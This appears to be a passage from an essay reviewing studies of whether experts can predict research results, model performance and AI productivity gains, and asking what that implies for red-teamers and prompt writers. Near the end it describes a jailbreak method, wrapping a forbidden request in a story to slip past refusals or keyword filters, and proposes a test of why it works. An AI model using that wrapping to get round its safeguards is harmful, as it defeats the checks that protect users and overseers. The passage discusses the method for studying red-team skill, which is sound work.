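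Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics. About two-thirds had published on their assigned topic, and the researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. Each group's majority vote was counted as its answer, and these votes were right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on earlier results, and that could look up older papers, was right for 29 (64.4%).

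With only 45 pairs, the 95% interval for the experts' accuracy runs from about 35% to 63%. They may have done no better than chance, or they may have had a modest skill that the test was too small to detect. Distinguishing 60% accuracy from chance takes about 195 pairs, at the usual 5% false positive rate and 80% power. The trained system's interval, about 50% to 77%, overlaps with the experts' interval. These pairs were also harder than most, since the same system was right 77% of the time on the full set of 1,585.

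Wen and colleagues also picked out the best of the five experts on each topic, and together these scored 60%. They treat this as a ceiling on human performance, but it is not evidence of skill. Topics had nine pairs on average, and if five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the best score among them would average about 69%. The experts' answers tended to agree, which lowers that figure somewhat, but the score would still have to be much higher than 60% to suggest that some of them were skilled.

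An expert's answer matched the majority 75% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins. So the experts shared some intuitions, but those intuitions didn't help them here. One may have been a preference for complex mathematics. Wen and colleagues report that the experts were often misled when the more mathematically complex method was the worse one, much as the Chapmans' students saw links that only sounded plausible.

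### Whether there was anything to learn

The trained system's 77% on the full set shows that the descriptions contained useful clues, so the experts did not fail because the results were impossible to predict. The system had the advantage of feedback, since it had learned from 6,000 pairs with the right answer attached. In another part of the study, which used unpublished ideas, researchers spent an average of 103 hours putting each idea into practice. At that rate, one person would need about 300 years of full-time work to try out 6,000 ideas. Researchers also learn from other people's papers, but they seldom predict the results first and then score their predictions.

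In a May 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan also found learnable patterns. They trained a small open model on about 10,600 pairs of research ideas drawn from public leaderboards. The model then predicted the winner in 77.1% of new pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the winner with the two ideas shown in either order, so random guessing would score about 25%.

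Wen and colleagues used the same strict rule for their system, whereas an expert who guessed would be right half the time, so the comparison favored the experts. Their verdict on untrained models also looks too harsh. They say these models did no better than chance because GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, but under the strict rule it would have scored only 25% by guessing afresh each time.

The newest models can do something similar without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, October 2026) asked five models how much a proposed change would raise or lower a machine-learning program's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of 269 changes, and the actual results accounted for about half of the variation in its predictions. It did far better on some tasks than others, and all five models underestimated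 the size of large changes. Neither this study nor the May follow-up tested people on the same questions, so neither shows whether an experienced engineer would have done better.

All these tests concern research methods or machine-learning programs. Red-teamers predict different things, such as whether a particular wording will get past a refusal, and they have usually had far more practice at it. Wen and colleagues' closest test used 33 pairs built from the unpublished ideas, which were new prompting methods. The trained system was right about 21 of them (63.6%), but no experts judged those pairs. The result for the 25 researchers shouldn't be applied to red-teamers, though it is evidence against assuming that knowledge of the field is enough to predict well.

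### Predicting a model's scores

A more direct test is to describe a task and ask how well a particular model will do on it. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave seven PhD students in language processing and machine learning 20 task descriptions each. For each description, the students predicted the accuracy that a published paper had reported for GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

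The students' predictions were off by an average of 19.6 percentage points. Guessing the average score every time would have been off by 21.7. The students had some sense of which tasks were harder, since their predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with the real scores, but they were poor at estimating the scores. GPT-5 had a smaller average error on the same descriptions. This was a pilot with only 140 predictions, and the descriptions left out the test questions, which an experienced user would want to see.

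People who predict poorly overall can still know which of their predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (2026) asked experts in the natural sciences to predict the results of experiments in their own specialties. They were right only about 20% of the time overall, but about 80% of the time on the questions they considered most predictable and about 5% of the time on those they considered least predictable. A red-teamer who could judge their own predictions this well would be worth listening to when confident, even with low overall accuracy. Wen and colleagues' experts gave only a choice and a reason for each pair, so their results don't show whether they could tell which of their predictions to trust.

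### From one answer to the next

When a new model comes out, many people try a few favorite questions and decide from the answers what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied this kind of inference with members of the public. A participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such responses across 79 kinds of task.

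For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. They reasonably saw no connection between knowing about a television comedy and doing arithmetic. When the researchers trained a small language model to imitate the participants, it predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

People's inferences often failed because models have uneven abilities. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly answered an economics question that required a calculation, then got a plain arithmetic problem wrong. It kept track of soccer players swapping positions in one puzzle but lost track in another with almost the same wording. Participants who saw the first answer in each pair expected the model to succeed again, because a person who could do the first task could nearly always do the second.

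To compare eight models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

score = *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is the person's estimate of the chance that it is right. The number *α* sets how much a wrong answer matters. It is 1 for someone willing to use the model when it is more likely right than wrong, and 99 for someone who insists on 99% confidence. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the maximum possible, so a perfect predictor would get 1.

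GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the 50% standard, with 0.569, and last at the 99% standard, with 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The second ranking is weak evidence for this, because the best model at the 99% standard scored 0.392, only 0.013 higher than GPT-4.

The low scores matter more than the ranking. At the 50% standard, a person who gave every question a 60% chance of being answered correctly would score 0.56 with a model that was right 80% of the time and 0.47 with one that was right a third of the time. The actual scores ran from 0.466 to 0.569. At the 99% standard, where wrong answers determine nearly all of the score, the same person would score about 0.4 with any model. The published figures are close to this, which suggests that people had little idea which questions a model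 would get wrong.

The figures come from the small model that imitated the participants, who saw only one answer from an unnamed model. An experienced user has seen thousands of answers and may well have learned where a familiar model tends to fail. That knowledge helps less with a new model, which may have different weaknesses.

### Developers who felt faster

In early 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested whether software developers know if AI saves them time (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for each of the 246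 tasks.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, forecast | −24% |
| The developers, looking back | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

The developers made a claim about an intervention, that using AI speeds up the work, but it actually slowed them down. Doing the work hardly changed their minds, and afterward they still believed AI had saved them a fifth of the time. The outside experts' forecasts were even worse, although they had a description of the study and were offered money for accuracy.

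Yet the same developers were fairly good at predicting how long a task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't. Feedback probably explains why they predicted task times better than the effect of AI on those times. A developer finishes hundreds of tasks and sees how long each one took, but never sees how long the same task takes both with and without AI. Similarly, a user who adds a pet phrase to every prompt never sees the results without it.

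The trial also shows that finding a cause is much harder than measuring an effect. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown, using interviews, surveys and 143 hours of screen recordings labeled in roughly ten-second steps. They found evidence for five reasons and against six, and could not decide about the other nine. The five include the developers' optimism about AI and their deep knowledge of their own projects. One of the undecided reasons is that developers accepted slower work because it took less effort. If so, they may have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier, but this is a guess.

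### Later estimates from METR

The slowdown result is out of date for current tools. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on large projects they knew extremely well. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported in February that the results leaned toward a speedup (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

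METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The study therefore missed the people and tasks most likely to show a large benefit. Developers who won't work without AI may be right that it helps them, but like the people in Matute's experiment who acted at every opportunity, they have no baseline to compare against.

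In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had improved their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast (67% less time). Their estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR expected this difference because people use AI for extra jobs, such as building a dashboard, that are quick to do but not worth much.

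METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they adjusted their answers because they knew about the earlier trial, though it acknowledges that they may have adjusted too far or may do different work. It also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

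The gap between the survey's threefold speedup and the trial's 18% doesn't measure how much people exaggerate, because the figures come from different people and the trial probably missed the tasks where AI helps most. The early 2025 trial remains the better evidence on this point because it compared developers' beliefs with their own measured times.

### Skill without an explanation

In all these tests, people have to put a prediction into words or numbers, but a skilled person may know more than they can say. A red-teamer might have a feel for what will work on a model and be unable to explain it, or might give a poor explanation because somebody asked for one. The testers who sensed something off about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before OpenAI released it may have had this kind of skill.

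The best evidence that people learn what suits the model they are using is an experiment by Jahani and colleagues, in which people tried to reproduce a picture with an image generator. Nobody told them which generator they had, and none were expert prompt writers. DALL-E 3 users' prompts were on average 24% longer than those of people using the weaker DALL-E 2, and the difference grew with each attempt. The longer prompts had about the same share of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were as descriptive as the rest. When the researchers ran these prompts on DALL-E 2, they did no better than the prompts DALL-E 2 users had written.

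The task was a kind environment in Hogarth's sense, because the target stayed on the screen, each attempt produced a picture to compare with it, and the model didn't change. Participants could see what was missing and add it to their prompts. Adapting their prompts brought a modest gain, about a tenth of the typical spread in how closely pictures matched the target, but the gain appeared among both strong and weak performers.

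The theory that longer, more detailed prompts give better pictures would have fitted everything one of these participants had seen. But in a third version of the experiment, GPT-4 secretly rewrote people's prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, often adding detail, and this reduced DALL-E 3's advantage by 58%. Some of the added details were irrelevant, and others changed what the person had meant. Detail probably helped only when it described the target, though the experiment did not test which changes to a prompt made the difference. A participant could therefore have become better at the task while believing a misleading rule.

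Mule and colleagues' trained models also show that a predictor can be skilled without explaining its predictions well. The model with the highest score on the main test gave its choice without reasons. Another learned to give reasons, but sometimes its only reason was that one idea was "more recent", even when neither description contained a date. It was still right 71% of the time, and it was the best of their models on the pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected. Because it predicted well even though some of its reasons were unfounded, its accuracy and its reasons need to be judged separately.

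Tacit skill is therefore a good reason to see what practitioners can do before dismissing them for a bad explanation. Their skill can be tested without asking them to explain it. A red-teamer with a feel for a model should break it in fewer attempts than a newcomer with the same tools, on tasks neither has seen before. A prompt writer with tacit skill should write revisions that beat a colleague's on new examples, when the grader doesn't know who wrote which.

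Testing an explanation requires a case where it and its rivals predict different results. Many red-teamers have succeeded by wrapping a forbidden request in a story. One red-teamer might think this works because the model treats fiction as harmless, and another might think it works because the story avoids words that a filter looks for. Both expect the story to work, so another success doesn't show which of them is right. They could write the same story with those words included, record their predictions, and run it enough times to see whose prediction holds.
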